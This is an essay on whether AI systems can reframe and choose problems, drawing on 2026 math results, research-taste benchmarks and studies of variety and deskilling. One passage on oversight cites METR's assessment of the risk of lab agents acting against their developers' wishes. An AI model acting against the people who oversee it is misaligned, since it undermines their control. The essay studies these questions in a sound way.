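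In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. Nine mathematicians simplified the proof and commented on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to one of many number systems called number fields. Erdős's method uses more and more primes within this field. As Arul Shankar, one of the nine, points out, the new proof keeps the primes fixed and varies the field instead. It uses a sequence of fields of increasing degree, which roughly means increasing dimension, and projects the resulting points onto the plane.

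Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains why this was hard to see. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace its number field with another fixed one, but this gives exactly Erdős's result again. Nothing suggests that the choice of field matters, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. MacGregor and his co-authors described this kind of trap, in which solvers abandon a direction because the first step brings no visible progress. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of fields of increasing degree, but found the idea daunting and got nowhere. Timothy Gowers had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

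In its written reasoning, the model remarked that the enormous degree of some constructions might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". This is a good example of reframing, because it turns an obstacle into a resource. Shankar reports that the model was looking for a counterexample in most of its reasoning, running quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, and that it became methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

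The proof's ingredients already existed. Mathematicians had used similar sequences of fields in coding theory and in packing spheres. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The proof can still count as a reframing, because the colour argument for the checkerboard also uses only knowledge the solver already has. Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, believes the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. But they had no particular reason to look, because most people believed the conjecture. If Wood is right, the mathematicians lacked a reason to change the frame more than they lacked technical ability.

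People also improved the result. Sawin simplified the argument by noticing that a single prime was enough, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially strengthened the result within weeks.

### The Unique Games proof

A proof OpenAI published in October 2026 suggests that AI systems can reframe a problem by doing more than importing known ideas, though the unit distance result might suggest otherwise. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the Unique Games Conjecture as, roughly, the claim that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

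Proofs of this kind often need a code, a way of writing a possible solution so that a few random checks can show whether it is genuine. Researchers already had standard codes for this. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote in messages quoted in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Moshkovitz called the construction recursive and alien, but thought that a proof using a more natural code might exist. These were first impressions from the night of the release, and Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. They are still useful evidence because few people knew the existing approaches better.

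Xie (2026) reached the same conclusion from a slower reading in *What the Machine Invented*, which examined 38 of the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's release, using AI readings of each proof and searches for earlier versions of its main ideas. Xie describes a decoder in the new code that gives honest solutions some protection from random noise, while the noise exposes a broad class of false ones. This lets the proof use an existing theorem unchanged. Xie graded the construction "new", the highest of four grades, though the grades are provisional because the searches could have missed earlier versions.

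Xie's survey also contains a reframing that resembles the one from the checkerboard. OpenAI's proof that a computer can multiply large *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps shows that a fast enough method must exist, without giving one. People who had looked for explicit methods were in a similar position to someone placing dominoes, while the proof only had to establish what was possible. The most common pattern in the survey, however, is the use of known methods in new settings. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the great frameworks of modern mathematics.

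Famous proofs are also a poor guide to what AI systems usually do, because companies publicise their best results. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent papers. In up to three attempts at each conjecture, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, of which 84 per cent passed a check by another copy of the model. Of the counterexamples from the first two attempts, about 60 per cent of those that passed were "off-the-shelf", meaning examples a specialist would routinely try, and the rest were standard constructions. The third attempt used a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, on the remaining conjectures, and its counterexamples typically took a less obvious modification or a more involved argument. The responses introduced very few new definitions, which is weak evidence that the models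 rarely invented new concepts.

### Is it only search?

A sceptic could say that none of this is reframing, because a computer that tries enough things will eventually get lucky. Gowers took this possibility seriously. He recalls in Alon and colleagues that he first thought the unit distance conjecture had been proved, and was relieved to learn it had been disproved, because a machine might find a counterexample without deep insight.

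The scale of some later work makes this suspicion understandable. Xinhua's *AI科研成果井喷，人类科学家何为* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

But it matters what a system searches through. Trying every placement of dominoes is a search within one representation, and no search of that kind could have settled the unit distance problem. In the worked example in Alon and colleagues' simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for *n*^ε to reach even 2. A computer comparing arrangements of points would never have found the advantage, because it is undetectable at any size a computer could store.

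A system can also search among representations. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, describes how copies of an Anthropic model looked for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined them and tested them. This is search, but Kaplan and Simon describe human insight as search too, so a result can come from both search and reframing. We still need to explain how the solver finds a good representation among so many bad ones.

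Gowers suggests a way of measuring this. Imagine giving an expert just enough hints to reconstruct a proof. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

because a solver without hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. Suppose each hint picks one of about a thousand standard moves, which takes about 10 bits. Two hints then leave a million combinations and four leave a trillion. Thousands of agents might get through the first number by brute force, but to cope with the second they would need some sense of which moves to try first.

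Gowers's hints for the unit distance problem begin with "look for a counterexample" and go on to generalising Erdős's grid and letting the fields grow while the primes stay bounded. He guessed that the full list would be fairly short, so the model could have found the result with a lot of patience and only moderate judgement. But he saw no obvious sign in the model's reasoning that it explored possible hints less efficiently than people do, though each written step could hide a great deal of computation. He expected AI results that would be harder to explain away, and the Unique Games proof, which uses an unfamiliar code, followed within five months.

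Researchers could test the difference more directly by taking problems with a known reframing and giving a system either a hundred times more computing or a single hint that names the new representation. If the system solves the problems with the hint but not with the extra computing, it was stuck in its old representation. If a modest amount of extra computing works as well as the hint, the system can find the new representation by itself, and the number of others it tried first would indicate how well it chooses which to try.

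Another test is whether the solver can use the new representation for something else, as people could with the coin puzzle once they saw the moves as a closing claw. *PotARCin* (2026) checks this with puzzles from the first ARC test, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. The models also had to define the rule, classify examples by it, generate new ones, edit them and apply the rule in reverse. Claude 4.6 Opus produced the right grid 87.6 per cent of the time but passed all five further tests on only 37.6 per cent of tasks. Some drop is inevitable with five tests instead of one, and the model ran on a low reasoning setting. But it defined the rule correctly only 66.8 per cent of the time, so in at least a fifth of cases it produced the right grid without correctly stating the rule. People can also apply rules they can't put into words, so a fair comparison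 would need human scores on the same tests.

### What the answer changes for an overseer

Whether an AI system found a proof by luck or by insight matters for oversight because it affects where the system's ability is likely to carry over. It hardly matters to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, since a proof checker will accept the proof either way.

A system that tries thousands of representations needs a way to check which one works. Mathematics has proof checkers, and ARC-AGI-3 shows when a level is complete. A hospital that wants fewer missed appointments has no comparable test. In a minute, an AI system could list a hundred ways to see the problem, but no program can confirm which is right, so somebody has to ask patients or try a change. If the system succeeds mainly by trying many ideas and checking them, its record in mathematics is weak evidence of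 how well it would choose here. If it has also learned which representations are promising, that judgement might carry over, but the mathematical results can't show this because a reliable test was always available.

Even a perfect test can only select good answers to the question as written. Some of the counterexamples in Jenne and colleagues' sample were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single point, that the mathematicians had probably meant to exclude. The models sometimes identified this problem themselves and suggested how to amend the conjecture. In the unit distance and Unique Games proofs, the system changed how the problem was represented but not the question people had posed.

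The advantage premise therefore no longer holds in general. A person who spent an hour suggesting new representations to a leading AI system working on a well-posed mathematical problem would probably add little, unless they were one of a few specialists. They would add more on problems where no automatic test checks the system's choice of representation, especially if they know something about the situation that nobody has written down.

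## Whether AI can choose which problem to work on

In the unit distance and Unique Games proofs, an AI system found a new way to represent a question that people had asked long before. Choosing which question to work on is a separate ability, and it is the one many people mean when they say humans should keep control of framing. Proof checkers can't grade this ability, so researchers have tried to measure it mostly by comparing AI systems' choices with those of scientists or by asking other AI systems to judge those choices. AI systems tend to score poorly, but people would probably score poorly on several of these tests too.

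### Who chooses the problems now

In early 2026, people apparently still set the direction of research at the leading AI companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This evidence predates the current models, and METR was assessing the risk of agents acting against their developers' wishes, not studying how managers pick topics. The evidence also doesn't show whether people choose better than agents would. A company might keep the choice with people out of habit, or because a bad agenda does far more damage than a bad experiment.

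In mathematics the answer is less clear. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups and said it had given its model about 4,000 problems. According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the model was usually given a question rather than finding one itself. But OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* does not explain whether people or models compiled the list of problems. Even if a model did, it was presumably choosing among questions that mathematicians had already posed. Two months before the release, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traced AI's greatest mathematical successes to questions posed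 by one mathematician, Paul Erdős.

The release also suggests that choosing problems well can matter less to an AI company than to a mathematician. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI reported full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 6 per cent of the 4,000. It estimates that each result cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars in computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI could have tried all 4,000 for between 400,000 and 4 million dollars. A mathematician with time for only a few hard problems in a decade needs good taste to pick them, but a company can attempt thousands at once and fail at most of them, as long as it can tell which attempts succeeded.

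### What agents propose after reading a new paper

Kanke tested research taste on problems that the models had to find for themselves. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven papers on natural language processing published in August or September 2026, recent enough that there was little follow-up work to copy. For each paper, each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies, in which two made proposals, one criticised them and one made the final decisions. It had to propose five small experiments, each with a hypothesis and a threshold that the result had to pass. It then estimated each experiment's chance of passing and ranked the five by how much they deserved to be pursued. One of the 84 runs produced nothing because the provider refused the request, which left 415 experiments.

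Separate AI agents then attempted every experiment, including the lowest-ranked, and delivered results for 412. Three AI auditors judged whether each one was sound and valuable, and two AI judges searched the literature for similar work.

The auditors and judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments (47 per cent) as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. Of the experiments delivered, 66 per cent built on the paper, 24 per cent checked one of its claims and 5 per cent opened a new direction. The models also converged on similar ideas. One paper had a correctness argument in its appendix, and all eight runs of the four larger models began by proposing the same check of that argument.

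Kanke concludes that current agents are better at examining a paper and taking its obvious next steps than at moving beyond it. This fits what the agents did, but nobody gave human researchers the same task. If a supervisor gave doctoral students seven new papers and asked for five short experiments on each, most of their proposals would probably build on the papers too. The experiments also had to fit into 45 minutes on one machine, which left little room for a new direction.

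The agents were less impressive at ranking experiments than at proposing them. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well. The agents' ranking beat this method by 3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −8 to 15), so the data neither show nor rule out a useful advantage.

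The agents tended to write the obvious experiments first, and they often ranked the first one they wrote highest. In 61 per cent of runs, the first experiment they wrote was on a list of follow-ups that some model had drawn up from the paper alone, compared with 35 per cent for the fifth. Their first choices also passed their thresholds more often (47 per cent) than their last choices (29 per cent). An agent that worked through its ranking on a limited budget would therefore tend to get predictable results, and a person looking for surprises would do well to read the whole list.

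Kanke also scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192. Forecasting the typical pass rate every time would have scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts were somewhat informative. But a fresh copy of the same model, which was given only the paper and the five plans, did about as well, so the agents' extra reading gave them no measurable advantage.

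The thresholds show how much framing can affect what counts as success. In four runs, the models tested whether a system's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. They set the threshold at 5 percentage points in three runs, which passed, and at 8 in the fourth, which failed. All the reviewers thought the fourth result also supported the hypothesis, so a manager who counted passes would have misjudged that run.

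It is not clear which model had the best taste, because that depends on whether originality matters more than a result that others can build on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that were unobvious and went beyond the paper. But the AI reviewers more often recommended a larger study for the experiments proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which stayed closer to the paper.

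Models produced all of these labels, and two of the three auditors were also among the six models under test, so the auditors may overlook the same things as the proposers. When Kanke asked the six models to rank one another's experiments, their first choices were less likely than a random pick to be unobvious and go beyond the paper. The auditors also favoured obvious follow-ups. If proposers and auditors both undervalue unusual ideas, their agreement will make the proposers' taste look better than it is.

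Other research suggests that the figure of 194 worthwhile experiments could be too high, and that the auditors may have overlooked some of the best ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews of papers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. Kanke cites one study in which models were strongly biased towards approving proposals as sound, and another in which AI judges reproduced experts' preferences little better than chance. Having people grade a sample would help to settle both questions.

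For experiments this small, ranking the proposals hardly matters. A single agent's five proposals cost about 15 dollars on average, including running them all. An hour of a researcher's time usually costs more, so it makes more sense to run all five than to spend an hour choosing between them. Good judgment about which proposal to pursue becomes valuable when the next step takes months.

### Predicting what a field will do next

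*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by AI agents with papers by human researchers. The agents, based on six models, wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The human papers were published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

One score compares reading. For any two documents, it takes the number of earlier works that both cite and divides it by the number that either cites. The other score compares ideas. An AI model summarises each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each human paper, the method finds the five most similar proposals and checks whether at least one of them matches on each part. The paper's score is

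*s* = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *mᵢ* is 1 if part *i* has a match and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *wᵢ* is −log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so rare matches count for more. In machine learning systems, for instance, 28.3 per cent of human papers shared a problem with a similar human paper but only 4.0 per cent shared an approach. The weights are therefore 1.8 and 4.6, and matching an approach counts about two and a half times as much as matching a problem.

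The "human level" comes from comparing the human papers with one another in the same way. It is only about 12 on a scale from 0 to 100, because even researchers in the same area rarely have the same idea. The AI proposals scored about 2, or 18 per cent of the human level. On citations, they reached 26 per cent of the human level. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

Zhong and colleagues published separate figures for four parts of the idea for two of the models. Averaged over the four areas and the different ways of instructing the agents, the shares of human papers with a match were:

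| Part of the idea | Other human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

Both models matched people much more often on what to study and why than on how to study it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach. This conflicts with the usual claim, which de Véricourt made about halicin and Dota 2, that people supply the problem and machines work out the rest.

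The contrast is weaker than it looks, because approaches are more specific than problems and people rarely match one another on them either. Llama 4 Scout was about equally far behind people on both, reaching 26 per cent of the human level on problems and 31 per cent on approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 8 per cent on problems to 5 per cent on approaches and below 1 per cent on research plans. These figures don't suggest that models are weakest at choosing problems, though both models were far below the human level there too.

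Matching human ideas is also a doubtful measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but when eleven reviewers rated a sample of documents without knowing the source, its proposals got the lowest average rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. The researchers of 2026 also had an advantage, because they could read each other's new work and react to that year's events. A person who had read nothing published after December 2025 would also have trouble anticipating their ideas.

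The reviewers rated the AI proposals lower overall, especially on their chance of success (50, against 71 for the human papers). They were most doubtful about proposals that resembled no human paper, and Zhong and colleagues infer that these were weak ideas more than missed opportunities. But the human papers described finished work that somebody had thought worth publishing, while nobody had tried the proposals. The reviewers also correctly identified 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their ratings. None of the six models was among the most capable of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller for the best models.

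### Agreement with authors, citations and journals

A simpler test asks models to choose between two directions for the same project. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) made 80 such pairs from 19 machine learning papers. In each pair, one option was a next step recommended in the paper, and the other came from a similar paper. For example, one team had trained an AI agent to search biomedical papers. The team recommended giving the agent tools for following citations, and the other option was to let experts approve and redirect the agent's decisions.

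Each model chose between the two options in every pair twice, once in each order, and counted as agreeing with the authors only if it chose their option both times. Random choices would agree 25 per cent of the time. The eight models agreed with the authors on 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs. They chose the other option both times on 15.0 to 36.2 per cent of pairs, and often several models did so on the same pair.

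Ten people also answered some of the questions, and 61 per cent of their choices agreed with the authors. They saw each pair only once, whereas the models saw it in both orders, so the scores aren't directly comparable. As a rough comparison, about 76 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's individual choices agreed with the authors, since it chose their option in both orders for 67.5 per cent of pairs and in one order for another 17.5 per cent. This doesn't show that the model has better taste, because there were only ten people and they answered only 23 of the 80 pairs. But the people also often disagreed with the authors, which undermines any argument that models lack taste because they do so.

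A program that picked the option whose text was more similar to the project description would have agreed with the authors on 80 per cent of pairs, more than any of the models did. High agreement therefore doesn't require judgement. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, and in the biomedical example it would be hard to call either option a mistake.

Citations and journal prestige make an even worse standard. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, asked ten models to score 300 published papers from six disciplines and compared the scores with an index. Citations make up 29.5 per cent of the index, journal prestige 15.3 per cent, and the team's size and international spread 10.1 per cent. A scientist who worked alone on a neglected problem would therefore lose marks for working alone. Most models did better when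 they could look up such data, as expected when the data determine much of the index score.

On three parts of the index that concern originality, the models' scores barely correlated with the official ones. The models may be poor judges of originality, but the formula for the official scores may equally be at fault, because Gao and colleagues based it on features such as reference lists and topic labels, not on expert opinion. The benchmark also uses finished papers, so it tests how well models judge research more than how well they choose what to research.

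### What happened when people tried the ideas

The most informative comparison tested the ideas by having researchers carry them out. In an earlier experiment, experts had rated ideas from an AI system above those of human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one of these ideas, 24 from AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the project and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

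| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, so they lost their lead on every measure and ended up lower. The remaining difference was not significant when each idea counted once, but it was significant on most measures when Si and colleagues treated every review as independent. The second analysis overstates the evidence, because four or five reviewers judged each project and would tend to notice the same flaws.

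The ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to how good AI ideas are now. It is more worrying as evidence about human reviewers, because experts in the field preferred the proposals that later lost their lead. For most measures, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated, and for the AI ideas, higher excitement beforehand went with somewhat *lower* excitement afterwards. With 24 ideas, that reversal may be due to chance. But the experiment gives little reason to think that a human reviewer can reliably spot a badly chosen research problem by reading a proposal.

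### Finding problems in an organisation

Research proposals already exist in writing, but in a hospital or a company, somebody first has to notice that there is a problem. *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates* (Sabbah and Li, 2025) divides this work into *problem discovery*, searching for signs of trouble and interpreting them, and *problem definition*, narrowing these down to a statement that people can act on.

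Sabbah and Li argue that people have natural abilities for both but also predictable weaknesses. People can consider only a few possibilities at a time, look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and start discussing solutions before they have explored the problem. Language models can suggest many alternative framings, but they can also be biased, state falsehoods confidently and struggle with problems that have little structure. Sabbah and Li therefore recommend a structured collaboration, illustrated with one case from product development and one from social innovation. The paper is conceptual, so it proposes a plausible division of labour but doesn't measure whether the collaboration finds better problems.

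In the hospital with many missed appointments, the two steps may call for different people. A receptionist may have heard dozens of patients explain that they can't leave work. If nobody recorded this, a model won't have that information, but it could easily restate the problem once the receptionist mentions it. The receptionist's advantage is knowledge rather than skill at framing, and sharing that knowledge removes part of the advantage. The manager, who might have gone straight to sending reminders, could be worse placed than the model.

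### Where people still have an advantage

The premise that human overseers have an advantage over AI already fails for almost all of them on well-posed questions with a reliable automatic test. For small follow-up experiments, nobody has shown that people choose better than AI agents. The agents tend to prefer obvious experiments, which is a weakness, but human researchers may share it, and running all the experiments often takes fewer resources than choosing among them.

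Research programmes that take months or years are harder to judge. Trying all the options is too expensive, so a good choice matters a lot, and companies had good reason to be cautious about delegating that choice to AI in early 2026. The best direct evidence, from Si and colleagues, slightly favours people over an old model. The newer studies either lack an adequate human comparison or measure agreement instead of quality. The premise could be true here, but the evidence for it is weak.

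People have a firmer advantage over AI when a problem depends on unrecorded facts about a particular place. At a clinic, a receptionist, patient or nurse who knows those facts has this advantage, but a specialist in AI oversight who has never visited does not. People also have an advantage in knowing what they want. Patients, for example, can usually tell a hospital more about their own priorities than a model could guess.

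Nearly all of this research tested how well models and people propose or rank problems, but an overseer mostly needs to recognise when a system has chosen a bad one. The experts in Si and colleagues' experiment were not good at predicting from a proposal how the work would turn out, so *g* in the formula for the value of an hour's checking may be small for research problems even when an expert does the checking. It is probably larger when the checker can supply a missing fact, which takes no special talent for judging ideas.

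## What is lost when AI does the framing

Even if an AI system framed each problem as well as the people it replaced, the change might still do harm. Organisations using the same system might all view a problem the same way. People who no longer frame problems might get worse at it, or at noticing bad frames. They might also lose their say over what the work is for. Researchers can in principle measure the first two losses, but the third depends mainly on who has a right to decide.

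### Variety

A hospital that asks an AI system how to reduce missed appointments may lose little by getting a conventional answer. But if a thousand hospitals ask the same system, they may all send reminders, and nobody will learn whether evening clinics would have worked better. Kanke's agents kept proposing the same check of the same paper, which suggests that this could happen.

The largest study of variety is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature later published. It covers 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. The team trained a language model to recognise the use of AI from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

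To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another model to turn each paper into a point with 768 coordinates, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the average position *c* of each sample, and measured how far the most distant paper **p***ᵢ* lay from it:

*KE* = max ‖**p***ᵢ* − *c*‖

Over 1,000 repetitions, the median range, or "knowledge extent", was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. One unusual paper can determine the range of a whole sample, but a second measure, of how evenly the papers were spread, was consistent with this result.

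The study also found 22 per cent less interaction among scientists, but this measures only how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. Ten such papers form 45 possible pairs. If one paper cites the other in 9 of those pairs when the earlier work did not use AI, a 22 per cent drop would leave about 7 such pairs when the earlier work used AI.

Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, and the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* repeats this. But the study compares AI papers with other papers rather than science with and without AI. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, may cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. AI papers are also less than 1 per cent of the total, so they would hardly change a field's overall range unless scientists abandoned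 other topics to write them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

The study's best explanation is that scientists use AI where data are plentiful. If so, AI may influence framing by drawing people towards questions it can answer. However, most of the AI in the study consisted of older methods for finding patterns in data, which can't propose research questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when AI frames the problem.

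Experiments provide more direct evidence that people stay close to what an AI system shows them. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), people who saw AI-generated images while designing had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people who didn't. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), participants who designed health displays with AI often corrected or added to what the system had made, but seldom discarded its structure. De Freitas and colleagues suggest this happens because the ideas people read from a model come to mind more easily and crowd out others they could have remembered.

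The effect may last after people stop using AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. Those students' work was more creative while they used it and returned to its earlier level afterwards, but their ideas remained more alike.

When people's ideas become more alike, a group can do worse even if each member benefits. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made their answers more similar. People contributed less of the knowledge that the AI lacked, so groups that used AI were far less effective than groups without it. In a hospital, the discussion could lose the receptionist's knowledge of why patients stay away.

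None of these experiments asked people to frame a problem, but the 2025 experiment on which Fischer relied did. In that experiment, reported in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) gave 280 people with design experience a problem such as an office whose lunch tradition no longer works because the staff has grown. Of these, 62 worked alone and 218 used GPT-4o, either taking ready-made frames, chatting freely, or following a nine-step method based on Dorst's work. Fifteen designers with a strong understanding of reframing then rated the results without knowing how people had produced them.

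The frames were not significantly more novel or useful with AI than without it. Among the people who used the model, 93 said they had trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't new. One participant complained that the model didn't understand why the lunches mattered or that they had to stay casual. Shin and colleagues conclude that AI widens the gap between experts and novices, because among people who used it, experts wrote frames that were 12.5 per cent more novel than those of novices. That conclusion is shaky, since only 18 of the people who worked alone counted as experts, too few to show that the gap was smaller without AI. The raters judged each frame separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI group's frames were more alike.

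People's own frames can be narrow too. All nine of Dorst and Cross's designers had the same idea about newspapers without any help from AI. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) compared people with AI more carefully in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, then sorted the ideas by kind of fitness, psychological need and product form. The people's ideas covered 208 of the 810 possible combinations (9 × 9 × 10), while the model's covered only 89.

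The model covered less than people did because its sessions started in similar places, while different people started in different ones. Within a list of ten, people and the model branched out at the same slow rate, adding about one new category per idea out of a possible three. When Deng and colleagues told each session to answer as a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the model's total rose to 208, the same as for people. They then also had the model write short titles and make them more distinct before developing them. With 83 participants in each group, this version covered 240 combinations and people covered 196. Asking people to revise their ideas in the same way didn't help.

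Much of the loss of variety therefore comes from how people use the model, and they can reverse it. But they have to know to do so, and the problem may be growing. The first ideas of ten people covered about 14 of the 28 categories, compared with about 9 for ten sessions of GPT-4o and only 4 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten identical ideas would cover 3. An organisation that types in one question and accepts the first answer will get little of the variety that a better method could produce. Inventing a patient also will not reveal why real patients miss appointments at a particular clinic.

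It may also matter whether people use AI before or after thinking through a problem themselves. *Beyond One User and One Model* (2026) reports that AI suggestions led to confirmation bias when they came first, but were useful after people had done their own analysis. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time did best on an essay task if they worked alone before using a language model. Under time pressure, those who had the model from the start did best. Overseers are usually short of time, so they have an immediate reason to use AI from the start, even if it narrows what they consider.

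### Skill

Nobody seems to have measured whether people who let AI define problems get worse at defining them, or at judging a frame that somebody else has written. The studies from 2025 and 2026 concern other skills, and even for those, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence of deskilling "nascent". It defines deskilling as the difference between how well people decide without an algorithm's help after a period of using it and how well they would have decided if they had never had it. Measuring this requires a comparison group without that help, which many studies lack.

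*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 354 people. One group could get immediate, correct answers to fraction problems from an AI assistant by typing "answer?". After the researchers removed the assistant without warning, this group did worse on three further problems and was less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout.

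Professionals may lose skill too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When they later worked without it, their detection rate was 22 per cent, down from 28 per cent before they started using it. Something else may have changed in that time, but a fall of a fifth would be serious for patients.

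Other results are more reassuring. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students in a course on mathematical proof who had earlier access to AI got higher homework marks, and the researchers detected no difference in the next exam, which everyone took without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found no significant harm from access to an assistant. The assistant gave complete solutions only on request, and fewer than 40 per cent of the people given the basic version ever asked for one. *Amplifier or substitute?*, a review of research on university students, found that AI benefited problem solving most consistently, citing examples in which it guided students or gave them feedback.

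How much thinking people hand over appears to matter more than whether they use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed, but the decline was more closely associated with how much they had reasoned for themselves than with how often they had asked. Weaker solvers may also have asked for help more often. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), an AI system that asked questions instead of answering them improved students' decisions about climate change, mostly in later steps such as involving the people affected and monitoring results. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the students got better at defining the problem.

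The nearest evidence on reframing comes from an older study, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), in which people who had used a language model were later worse at the kind of word puzzle that misled Wiley's baseball fans. Solving such a puzzle is very different from deciding what a hospital's problem is. Other evidence suggests that people feel less able to check AI's work. Over three rounds of a survey in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), confidence in checking AI answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7 to 68.1 per cent, though the respondents may have become more realistic about their skill rather than less skilled.

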